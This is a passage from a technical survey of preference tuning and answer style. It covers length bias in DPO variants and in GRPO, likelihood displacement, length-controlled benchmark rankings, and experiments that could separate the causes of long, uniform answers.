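Park and colleagues propose R-DPO, which subtracts α points of reward for each token. This adds α|y_w| − α|y_l| inside σ in the loss, where |y_w| and |y_l| are the lengths of the winning and losing answers. With α = 0.01, the added term is 1.5 for a pair with a 200-token winner and a 50-token loser, so the model initially learns less from that pair. If the lengths are swapped, the term is −1.5 and the pair initially gets about 4.5 times as much weight as the first. R-DPO kept answers close to the SFT model's length. Some versions gave answers as long as those from ordinary DPO with a heavy KL penalty, but had win rates 15 to 20 percentage points higher.

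Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, instead divide by length and drop the reference model:

r(y) = (β/|y|) × log π(y|x)

Meng and colleagues divide the reward by the answer's length, which makes it an average over tokens, and require the preferred answer to win by a fixed margin. With an average, raising every token's log-probability by the same amount in both answers no longer widens the gap when the preferred answer is longer. When they removed the division, the model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general requests, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

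That experiment is weak evidence about ordinary DPO. Without a reference model, a long answer starts with a much lower score than a short one, because each token lowers its log-probability, and training has to raise it a great deal for the long answer to score higher. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so both answers start at zero. Meng and colleagues found that the correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without the division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

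Even so, SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four settings tested. For one Mistral model on AlpacaEval 2, DPO's answers were about 60% longer than the SFT model's, and SimPO's were 26% longer than DPO's. Dividing by length removes one reason to write more, but a model can still learn that the preferred answers contain more material.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces the third correction, SamPO. For each pair of answers, SamPO randomly picks the same number of tokens from both and adds up only those. In the example above, it would use 50 of the long answer's 200 tokens, so both answers would gain 0.5 and the gap would stay the same.

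Lu and colleagues tested whether length matters to DPO by training the same 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection labelled by AI. The preferred answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. Across five benchmarks, the model trained on longer winners averaged 51.0, slightly above the starting model's 49.7. The model trained on shorter winners averaged 40.6, and its score for following instructions about format fell from 37.2 to 6.0. Training on the shorter winners with SamPO instead of DPO gave an average of 49.7.

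The same pairs did far less harm with SamPO than with DPO. One explanation is that DPO lowered the probability of nearly everything, which its formula allows when the preferred answers are short. But SamPO also ignores many of the tokens in the longer answers, so it may have prevented the collapse just by changing the model less.

#### Do the corrections shorten answers?

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) reports a newer comparison using only the human judgements from MultiPref, the set of labels in which both people and GPT-4 Turbo favoured verbose answers. The table shows average answer lengths in tokens from these tests and from those by Lu and colleagues.

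| Model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B (Lu) | 262 | 372 | 250 | 339 |
| Llama 3 8B chat model (Lu) | 421 | 422 | 377 | 375 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B (Ferrara) | 289 | 385 | 311 | 421 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Ferrara) | 310 | 378 | 317 | 383 |

DPO lengthened the answers of three of the four models. The Llama 3 chat model's answers stayed about the same length, which Lu and colleagues think is because it had already been through RLHF and DPO. R-DPO removed most or all of the added length. SamPO removed less than a third of the added length for Tulu 2, and in the newer tests, models trained with it gave answers at least as long as those trained with DPO. If the unequal number of tokens were the main cause of long answers, SamPO should have removed much more of the added length.

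R-DPO works more reliably because it penalises length whatever its cause, but for the same reason it can overcorrect. Its implicit reward predicted labellers' choices less well on MultiPref pairs that differed clearly in length than on other pairs, so it had apparently begun to score long answers too low. At a strength that Park and colleagues had used, it cut Qwen's answers to 138 tokens, and 70% of them contained Markdown formatting, compared with 62% under DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* similarly reports that suppressing one tendency can strengthen another.

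Ferrara and colleagues propose estimating how much labellers favour the longer answer and adding that bias to the predicted choice, so that the chat model doesn't have to account for it. This removed about half of the length that DPO had added. They also show mathematically that any such correction is limited, because we can't tell from the labels alone whether labellers are all biased towards length or choose long answers because length makes an answer better.

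Another of their results does suggest that DPO treats length differently from other features. Labellers favoured long answers and Markdown almost equally, choosing each about 73% of the time when only one answer had the feature. DPO made Qwen's answers 33% longer but raised the rate of Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which could have been chance. The researchers adjusted the Markdown rate for length, so the comparison isn't quite even. But a loss that adds up tokens gives length an advantage that Markdown doesn't have, so one would expect this result if the formula contributes to longer answers.

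Other recent tests also gave mixed results. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) repeatedly trained a model on newly generated pairs and found that neither R-DPO nor a simple length penalty shortened its answers much. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), dividing by length clearly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks. However, dividing by length has much the same effect as a smaller β, so it also weakened the penalty for moving away from the reference model. That weaker penalty, rather than the division itself, may have lowered the scores.

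Developers have adopted division by length anyway. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model trained with DPO on the average log-ratio per token, to stop length from affecting the gap. Because of the averaging, its β of 5 works out at 0.1 per token for a 50-token answer, so the penalty is much weaker than it looks.

### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so training can reduce the loss while making both answers less likely. If the log-ratio of the preferred answer falls by 1 and that of the rejected one falls by 3, the gap still grows by 2. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that it also occurs on test pairs that the model had not trained on.

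The lost probability has to go to other text. To see where it goes, Razin and colleagues trained small models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. The prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the gains went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

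They attribute this to the model representing "No" and "Never" in similar ways. Making "Never" less likely also makes "No" less likely, and the rest of the update favours tokens that differ from "Never", including "Yes". The same can happen with longer answers. When they trained a Llama 3 chat model to prefer refusals to dangerous requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers were most similar in the model's internal representation largely prevented the drop.

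#### Squeezing

Training can also shift probability towards the tokens that are already most likely, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores for tokens into probabilities. When training lowers one token's probability, the raw score of every other token rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains most.

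Suppose a model completes "Time is a" with "river" 60% of the time, "thief" 30% and "candle" 10%, and a labeller rejects "candle". One large step that lowers the log-probability of "candle" takes it to about 3% and raises "river" to 71%. "Thief" falls to 26%, although no label said anything against it. (This treats the raw scores as if training could adjust them directly. In a real model, tokens also affect one another through shared parameters.)

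Squeezing is stronger when the rejected answer is already unlikely, which becomes more common as DPO continues. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that the probability of the model's most likely answer rose during DPO, even though it was not the preferred answer. *SPS* (2026) derives the same effect for reinforcement learning that penalises unlikely answers. Squeezing could therefore make a model more uniform even without typicality bias in the labels. It happens during training rather than at the objective's optimum.

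However, the most likely text may not be good text. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* constructs the top answer by taking the most likely token at each position of an existing answer, and the resulting string isn't always grammatical. So a rise in the string's probability doesn't show that users would see the same fluent answer more often.

The link between displacement and length is less clear. Park and colleagues' models wrote answers longer than both the preferred and the rejected answers in their training pairs, so probability must have moved to long text outside the data. But the uniform shift could have caused that by itself, and experiments with one-token answers can't show whether displaced probability tends to go to longer answers.

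### Dividing by length in GRPO

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The difference, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, is the answer's advantage. GRPO then averages over the tokens in each answer, so a token in answer i gets roughly the weight

A_i / |y_i|

where A_i is the advantage and |y_i| is the length. If half the answers to a mathematics problem are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. A wrong answer of 100 tokens gets a penalty of 0.01 per token, but one of 1,000 tokens gets only 0.001, a tenth as much. Among right answers, the short one gets the stronger reward per token. The formula therefore favours short right answers and long wrong ones.

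Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this flaw and proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO. It removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics problems with both versions. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had levelled off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter than with GRPO.

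The formula explains only part of the growth in length. Models may also write more because working through a problem helps. Liu and colleagues found the same division by answer length in five widely used open-source implementations of PPO, although the published PPO formula doesn't contain it.

Dividing by length is a remedy in DPO but a flaw in GRPO. In DPO, the two answers share one comparison, and a difference in length can decide it. In GRPO, each answer already has its own reward, and dividing by length changes how strongly that reward affects each token. Mathematically, the plain sum over tokens is the right starting point in both cases.

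#### Later tests

The bias seems to be modest in ordinary GRPO. In *R²PO* (2026), after 100 steps of GRPO, a model's wrong answers to school mathematics problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while its right answers stayed at 212. This comparison used only 100 questions and came early in training. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method also produced longer answers when it used wrong answers as well as right ones.

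*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also reports that wrong answers ended up longer than right ones under GRPO. On its own, that could mean hard problems lead to both long answers and mistakes.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the effects of right and wrong answers on length roughly cancel out within a GRPO step. The formula favours shorter text when most answers are right and longer text when most are wrong. The paper finds a stronger bias in GSPO, a related algorithm that applies its limit on updates to whole answers instead of single tokens.

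Changing the average can introduce a new problem. The DAPO algorithm divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. If a group contains eight right answers of 100 tokens and eight wrong ones of 300, the wrong answers supply three-quarters of the tokens and have three times the influence of the right ones. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) concludes that neither way of averaging is fully satisfactory. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's updates are noisier.

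### From mathematics to chat

The GRPO formula does not require answers to be right or wrong. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* attributes the biases to the way the algorithm averages, not to verifiable rewards, so they should also occur when a reward model scores chat answers. Developers also use PPO for RLHF, so some of the extra length that researchers have blamed on reward models could have come from the code in PPO implementations.

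The size and direction of the effect are much harder to predict in chat. GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so some answers to a chat prompt always score above average and some below, and their effects on length may largely cancel. If the reward model favours long answers, the above-average answers will mostly be long, and dividing by length will weaken the reward for each of their tokens, which could even slow the growth in length.

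The mathematics experiments also involve a different kind of text from chat. Most of the tokens are step-by-step working, and a model that writes more of it may solve more problems. When a chat model reasons before it replies, the user may see only the final answer, which can stay short while the reasoning grows. The mathematics results are therefore good evidence that a detail of the loss formula can affect length, but weak evidence that this detail makes a chatbot's visible answers long.

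## How much of the change is what users want?

Some of the change is an improvement. Preference-tuned models produce more usable answers than base models, and one of their long answers often includes what a base model would spread over several. But most of the evidence about what people want comes from asking them, or an AI judge, to choose once between two answers. These single choices don't measure whether people still like a style after reading many answers written in it.

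### More good answers, with more repeats among them

A model can give varied answers just by making varied mistakes, which is why excluding wrong answers removed much of Olmo 3's apparent loss of variety in code and mathematics. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to count only the variety that a user could use. They prepared 108 open-ended programming tasks that described a program's input but not what to do with it. Base, SFT and preference-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families wrote 32 programs for each task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they always gave the same outputs.

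The basic score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts. Suppose two models each make 32 attempts. The first writes 8 valid programs, all different, and scores 8/32, or 0.25. The second writes 24 valid programs, but only 12 different ones, and scores 12/32, or 0.375. The second model scores higher even though half of its valid programs are repeats.

The real models behaved much like this. Preference-tuned models gave more useful variety than base and SFT models, although the advantage over SFT came mainly from models trained with reinforcement learning, and DPO alone made no clear difference. Preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models did among valid programs, but so many more of their programs worked that they still gave more useful variety overall. Someone who wants a few working programs quickly is better off with the preference-tuned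 model, but someone who can easily discard failures might find more different programs by running the SFT model for longer.

Shypula and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about stories, but the evidence is weaker. GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, and a pair's score was

quality of first × quality of second × (1 − similarity)

Two mediocre but different stories (quality 0.5 each, similarity 0.2) score 0.20, while two good but similar ones (quality 0.9 each, similarity 0.6) score 0.32. Preference-tuned models' stories were much more alike than base models' stories, but they scored higher because the judge rated their quality higher. If an AI judge overrates their polished style, the result overstates the benefit of tuning. The programs don't have this problem, because the researchers could check them by running them.

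### One long answer instead of several short ones

When a question has several reasonable answers, a model can give one of them each time or include them all in every answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses "distributional pluralism" for a model whose mix of answers matches that of a population, and "Overton pluralism" for one that presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A model that moves from distributional to Overton pluralism will write longer, more uniform answers without hiding any point of view.

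In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) found signs of this in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They sampled five answers to each of 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects and 50 open-ended questions from a set drawn partly from forums such as Reddit. The table gives results for the disputed subjects. GPT-4 judged helpfulness, and similarity is the share of distinct word stems that two answers have in common.

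| Model | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Similarity | Length (base = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 base with three sample exchanges | 4.00 | 0.23 | 5.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 11.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.37 | 0.45 | 2.6 |

The base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides. Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model had dropped useful material when answering the open-ended questions. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of it the chat model's answer covered. Base-model answers with material missing from the chat model's answer tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that quality control and the merging of several answers into one explain most of the apparent loss of variety.

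Merging doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In the paper's table, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's but even more alike, so a model's answers can be uniform without being long and comprehensive. The similarity score probably also rises with length alone, since any two long texts will share many common words.

In the second row, putting three human-written sample exchanges in the base model's prompt produced about 70% of the gain in helpfulness but only about a third of the rise in similarity. On the open-ended questions, it produced 68% of the gain and 57% of the rise. Much of the gain in helpfulness therefore doesn't require answers as uniform as the chat model's.

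Presenting both sides isn't always an improvement either. One of the questions asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and a reader may reasonably want a plain no. But a base model's spread of answers isn't a good standard for real disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many different answers can still miss positions people hold. Some developers now try to train models to merge several perspectives into one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RLHF to teach a small model to do this.

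Merging also can't explain why stories are uniform. A long answer to a disputed question can include the arguments from several short ones, but a story about a lighthouse keeper doesn't include the heist story the model might have written instead.

### How public rankings reward style

Developers want their models to rank well, and the rankings reward length. AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic benchmark, has a model answer 805 requests. GPT-4 Turbo then compares each answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when prompted to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% of the time when prompted to be concise.

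To correct for this, they fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = σ(ability + φ × tanh(d/s) + difficulty)

Inside σ, the Bradley-Terry function, the first term is the difference in ability between the two models, and the last term accounts for how hard each request is for them. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The function tanh levels off, so lengthening an already very long answer has little effect. Setting the middle term to zero estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long.

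With this correction, the detailed and concise versions of the baseline had win rates of 51.6% and 41.9%. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, with its win rate increasing from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral model that Snorkel had trained with DPO, whose answers were more than twice as long as that version of GPT-4's, fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues say the biggest falls were among open models trained with RLHF, and suspect that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

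The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the AI judge favored length more than voters did, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The correction created a new way to cheat. If a developer cuts nearly every answer down to a few characters but leaves the best ones intact, the formula treats the losses as an effect of brevity. Doing this raised GPT-4's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, and limiting the size of φ brought it down to 12.2%. The correction also didn't remove all the influence of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

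#### Style control in Chatbot Arena

*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) applies a similar correction to LMSYS's Chatbot Arena. For each pair of answers, it divides the difference in length by the total length. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 give 0.02. It does the same for the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. It then rescales all four differences and adds them to the Bradley-Terry model that produces the ranking.

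Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If one rescaled unit is one standard deviation, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal rival would win about 56% of the votes. The table shows how some ranks changed.

| Model | Original rank | Length removed | Formatting removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
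| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini owed much of their ranking to style, but ChatGPT-4o stayed first after the effect of style was removed. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, because newer models had become more expressive.

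Neither correction can distinguish padding from substance. If voters prefer an answer because it explains its reasoning, removing the effect of length also removes some of the credit for the explanation, as LMSYS acknowledges. The changes in rank show that style wins votes, but they don't show that voters are wrong to reward it.

### Is style part of the value?

In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert argues that critics were wrong to dismiss RLHF as mere "style transfer". He writes that people value style, and that retelling known stories well can produce a bestseller such as *Sapiens*. He uses "chattiness" for the tendency of RLHF models to write longer answers with more Markdown, emoji and bulleted lists. He thinks this happens because the average user likes longer, complete answers, and labellers' choices train the model to suit that user.

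To illustrate the change, Lambert asked two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 what RLHF is. The SFT version wrote four plain paragraphs. The DPO version wrote nearly twice as many words, with a numbered list of methods and lists of applications and challenges. He says the two answers contain similar information. Only the longer one explains that a model can infer a reward function from pairwise comparisons, but many of its other points are general remarks about bias or cost.

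Lambert distinguishes useful chattiness from the kind that only raises scores from an AI judge. Starling Beta rose ten places in Chatbot Arena after preference training made its answers longer, so he thinks the extra length helped people. Many other models of the time gained on AlpacaEval without a proportional gain in Chatbot Arena. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

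Lambert's best-known example is Llama 3, whose chat models scored extremely well in Chatbot Arena. He says people accept that this was because they were more fun, "more succinct and clever", than other models of their era. He cites no test of this explanation. It fits with a later result, in which Llama 3.1 405B kept its rank when LMSYS removed the effects of length and formatting, although that is a different model. If he is right, making answers longer was only one of the ways developers could please people and win their votes.

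### What developers ask for

Developers have begun to publish the style they want, which makes it easier to tell deliberate choices from accidents. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks for a professional tone by default. The model should sound like a colleague rather than "stuffy and formal", and its answers should be polite enough for a user to show to a teacher or doctor. If a user writes "Hello.", OpenAI approves of "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and rejects "Yo! What's up?" If the user writes "yooooooooo", it approves of the second reply and rejects the first.

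OpenAI makes Markdown the default format but asks for restraint with bold type and lists. It wants detailed answers on complicated subjects and short ones to simple factual questions, and notes that redundant text wastes users' time and developers' money. It also tells models to avoid clichés and excessive hedging, such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution".

By these standards, a courteous tone and some of the length are deliberate, while padding and stock phrases are faults. InstructGPT's "There is no clear answer" would now count as a fault, even though OpenAI's instructions to labellers in 2022 may have encouraged it. OpenAI's summaries of its two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, list no changes to the rules on length, formatting or tone.

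Repeating the same ideas seems to be a fault too. OpenAI asks models to be creative where appropriate and not always to choose the most predictable option. For a podcast about property in Las Vegas, it approves of the name "The House Always Wins" and rejects "homes in vegas". But OpenAI also wants models to behave consistently. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that specific rules reduce variation across similar prompts and make behaviour easier to understand. A steady register is useful because people who use an assistant for many tasks can learn what to expect. A company can want both a consistent manner and varied ideas, but training that rewards consistency may also reduce the variety of ideas.

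The Model Spec is weaker evidence about where the style came from. OpenAI first published it in 2024, more than a year after releasing ChatGPT, and says it partly describes how models already behave. The company may have liked a tone that training had already produced and written it down. OpenAI also says that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the document.

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat style as a default that users can change. Anthropic lets people set preferences for tone and formatting and customise Claude's writing style. This helps people who know what they want and ask for it, but everyone else gets the default.

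### One choice and a thousand answers

A person can prefer one answer to another without wanting every answer to be like it. Suppose a reader would give a lighthouse story 8 points out of 10 and a heist story 7, but would give a second lighthouse story only 4. The reader would choose the lighthouse story in a single comparison. Over two requests, a model that always wrote lighthouse stories would earn 12 points, while a model that wrote one of each would earn 15.

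More accurate labels wouldn't solve this problem. The usual reward model has no access to the reader's other conversations, so it can't score a second lighthouse story lower for repeating the first. Labellers read many answers, and some may tire of a style and start marking it down. But they may also work quickly and, as their instructions usually ask, judge each pair separately.

Evidence that readers tire of chatbots' habits is mostly indirect. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several corrections to ChatGPT's style in 2026. In early March, OpenAI reduced unnecessary caveats in response to users' feedback, and said that problems of tone and flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". Two weeks later, it cut teaser phrases such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". In May, it made a newer model less likely to give answers that were too long or full of bullet points.

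Five months before OpenAI cut back on the phrase "If you want", the Model Spec gave as a good example an answer about drawing faces that ends by offering to suggest exercises, "if you want to go that route". Such an offer is friendly and perhaps useful in one answer, but it becomes a mannerism when it ends every answer. OpenAI doesn't say that repetition was the reason for the change, though, and the phrases it removed may have been annoying the first time, especially "You'll never believe…".

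Another hint is that participants in Juzek and Ward's first experiment disliked abstracts that opened with "delve". If they already saw the word as a sign of a chatbot, then a word that had once seemed sophisticated had become a reason to reject a text.

Repetition can also have the opposite effect, as the psychological findings behind typicality bias suggest, and some users may find a predictable layout easier to read. The effect probably depends on which feature is repeated. A user may be glad to get a morning summary in the same format every day, but would have little use for the same joke every day.

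## Which experiments could separate the causes?

Researchers could separate the causes by training many versions of one chat model, each with a different combination of example answers, labels, reward and KL penalty. Changing only one of these at a time would miss interactions, because the causes can multiply each other's effects. The closest published experiment found this kind of interaction between the labels and the KL penalty, but it didn't measure length or formality.

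### Why percentage shares mislead

Suppose the reference model is twice as likely to write "river" as "thief" in a metaphor for time, and both words are equally good. If labellers favour familiar answers with strength α, the exact solution for RLHF raises those odds to the power γ = 1 + α/β. The table shows the odds of "river" after training.

| | Weak penalty (β = 0.1) | Heavy penalty (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
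| No typicality bias (α = 0) | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Typicality bias (α = 0.5) | 64 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |

One researcher starts from the 64-to-1 model, removes the labellers' bias and gets 2 to 1. She concludes that the labels caused 100% of the increase. Another keeps the biased labels, increases the penalty and gets 2.8 to 1. He concludes that the weak penalty caused 99% of the increase. Both did their experiments correctly, but the shares add up to 199%.

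The share of the increase attributed to each cause changes again if we start with a heavy penalty and no bias. Weakening the penalty alone then has no effect, and adding the bias alone raises the odds only from 2 to 2.8, so almost all of the increase requires both changes.

The SFT example answers also multiply the effect. If SFT had left the two metaphors equally likely, the odds would stay at 1 to 1 in all four cases, since 1 to any power is 1. If SFT had made "river" four times as likely, the biased labels and weak penalty would raise the odds to 4^6, or 4,096 to 1. These figures are for a choice of one token. The same logic applies to whole paragraphs, but the effect would be much smaller.

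A more useful question is how much a particular change would help in a particular pipeline. Fixing the labels could help a lot if the developer uses a weak penalty, but might make little difference if the penalty is heavy.

### Training every combination

A factorial experiment tests every combination of settings. All the models would start from the same base model and answer the same prompts, and the researchers would vary four things.

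| Ingredient | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | One answer per prompt, all from one model | Several answers per prompt, from many writers |
| Labels | Long, formal and familiar answers get a bonus | No bonus |
| Scorer | A reward model trained on the labels | The reward that produced the labels |
| Penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |

This gives 16 combinations. A model can settle by chance on any one of several equally good answers, so each combination needs more than one run. Three runs of each would make 48 in total.

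Nobody knows the exact reward behind people's choices, so a large reward model would have to stand in for the labellers in most of the experiment. The researchers could then add or remove a bonus for length and know exactly what they had changed.

Researchers would still need human labellers to find out how large the bonus should be. The labellers could choose between a formal answer and a casual rewrite with the same content and length, or between a short answer and a longer one that adds something useful. Researchers could repeat this with different groups of labellers and different instructions. If labellers told to reward brevity stop choosing long answers, better instructions might be a simple remedy.

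DPO has no separate reward model, so it doesn't fit neatly into the table. Researchers could train extra models with ordinary and length-normalised DPO, using the same labels that trained the reward model. Dividing by length also weakens the penalty that β controls, so they would have to choose β separately for each version.

Experiments should test every model for all three symptoms, because fixing one can worsen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, a penalty for length made a model more confident and less accurate. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that models overuse constructions that are shorter than equivalent wordings, and its authors suspect that pressure to pack in information pushes models towards difficult, unnatural language. If they are right, a length penalty could also make answers denser and more formal.

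#### What each suspect predicts

| Suspect | Uniformity | Formality | Length | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | More varied examples give more varied finished models | Tone follows the examples | Length follows the examples | Changing the examples makes no difference after preference training |
| Labels | Removing the bonus for familiarity restores variety | Removing the bonus for formality makes answers more casual | Removing the bonus for length shortens answers | The symptom is just as strong without the bonus |
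| Reward model | Training on the known reward gives more variety | Training on the known reward gives less formal answers | Training on the known reward gives shorter answers | The known reward gives the same result as the learned one |
| Objective | A heavier penalty preserves variety even with unbiased labels | A weaker penalty strengthens an existing preference | A weaker penalty strengthens an existing preference | Changing β makes no difference |
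| Loss formula | DPO narrows answers more than the exact solution predicts | No direct effect | Answers grow more when the formula adds up tokens | Length-normalised DPO gives equally long answers at the same quality |

A cause can explain some of these traits without explaining all of them. For example, if removing the length bonus shortened the answers but the stories were still about lighthouse keepers, the bias toward length in the labels would explain why the answers were long but not why the stories were alike.

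The table also shows why a single change can give an ambiguous result. If a heavier penalty makes the answers shorter, as expected from the objective, that is only because the labels or the reward model already favoured long answers. Researchers would have to repeat the test without the length bonus to see whether the penalty still mattered.

### Using a known reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, developed the method of replacing human labellers with a reward model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised chat models for the smaller models' scores and used the gold model to rate the results.

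The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning roughly followed

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly the smaller reward model's mistakes reduce it. Better reward models and more labels gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing.

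Gao and colleagues measured reward, not style, but researchers could use the same setup to study style. They would train one chat model on the learned reward and another directly on the gold score, then compare the models' answers at several points in training. If the model trained on the gold score also wrote long answers, errors in the learned reward model couldn't be the main reason for the length.

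The gold model's preferences are known, but they may also be biased towards long answers because the model learned from human choices. It always picked the answer with the higher score, even when the two scores were almost equal. People would disagree on such pairs, so a study of slight preferences needs noisier labels.

Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. An experiment that varies the penalty's strength, β, should therefore include a model trained with a weak penalty for a shorter time. If its answers are as varied as those of the heavily penalised model, the variety comes from less training rather than from the penalty itself.

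When comparing the style that different algorithms produce, it would be fairer to match models by the gold score of their answers than by their distance from the starting model. Matching by distance is unfair because reinforcement learning moved the model much further than picking the best of several answers did, for a similar gain.

#### Separating the objective from the training

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the method with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and made 300,000 pairs, and they used both exact and noisy labels. The gain in gold reward grew roughly as

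√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Once K is larger than log M, moving further from the reference model doesn't improve the answers any more. Any variety that a model loses beyond that point is therefore a pure loss.

Because of the logarithm, extra labels also raise the limit on the gain only slowly. If we ignore the constants in the formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit by about a quarter.

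One of their procedures would be especially useful here. Instead of training a chat model, they reweighted answers it had already written. With 600 answers to a prompt, researchers could apply the exact solution's factor, exp(r/β), to each one and see how much variety the objective removes by itself. Then they could train a real model with the same reward and β. If the reweighted answers were still varied and the trained model's weren't, the training process would be to blame. (At a very small β, nearly all the weight would fall on one or two of the 600 answers, so the comparison works best at moderate settings.)

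This would help show what kind of error causes over-optimization, which Lambert leaves open. The reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences, it may have overfitted its training data, or the error may come from training the chat model. If a gold model supplies the labels, researchers can test the first possibility by using a larger reward model, the second by adding more labels, and the third by comparing reweighting with real training.

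### The closest experiment so far

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested what happens when training favours one side of a disagreement. It used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values. One of them is about travel, and the choice is between a fixed schedule and deciding things along the way. The questions cover six pairs of values, such as individualism and collectivism.

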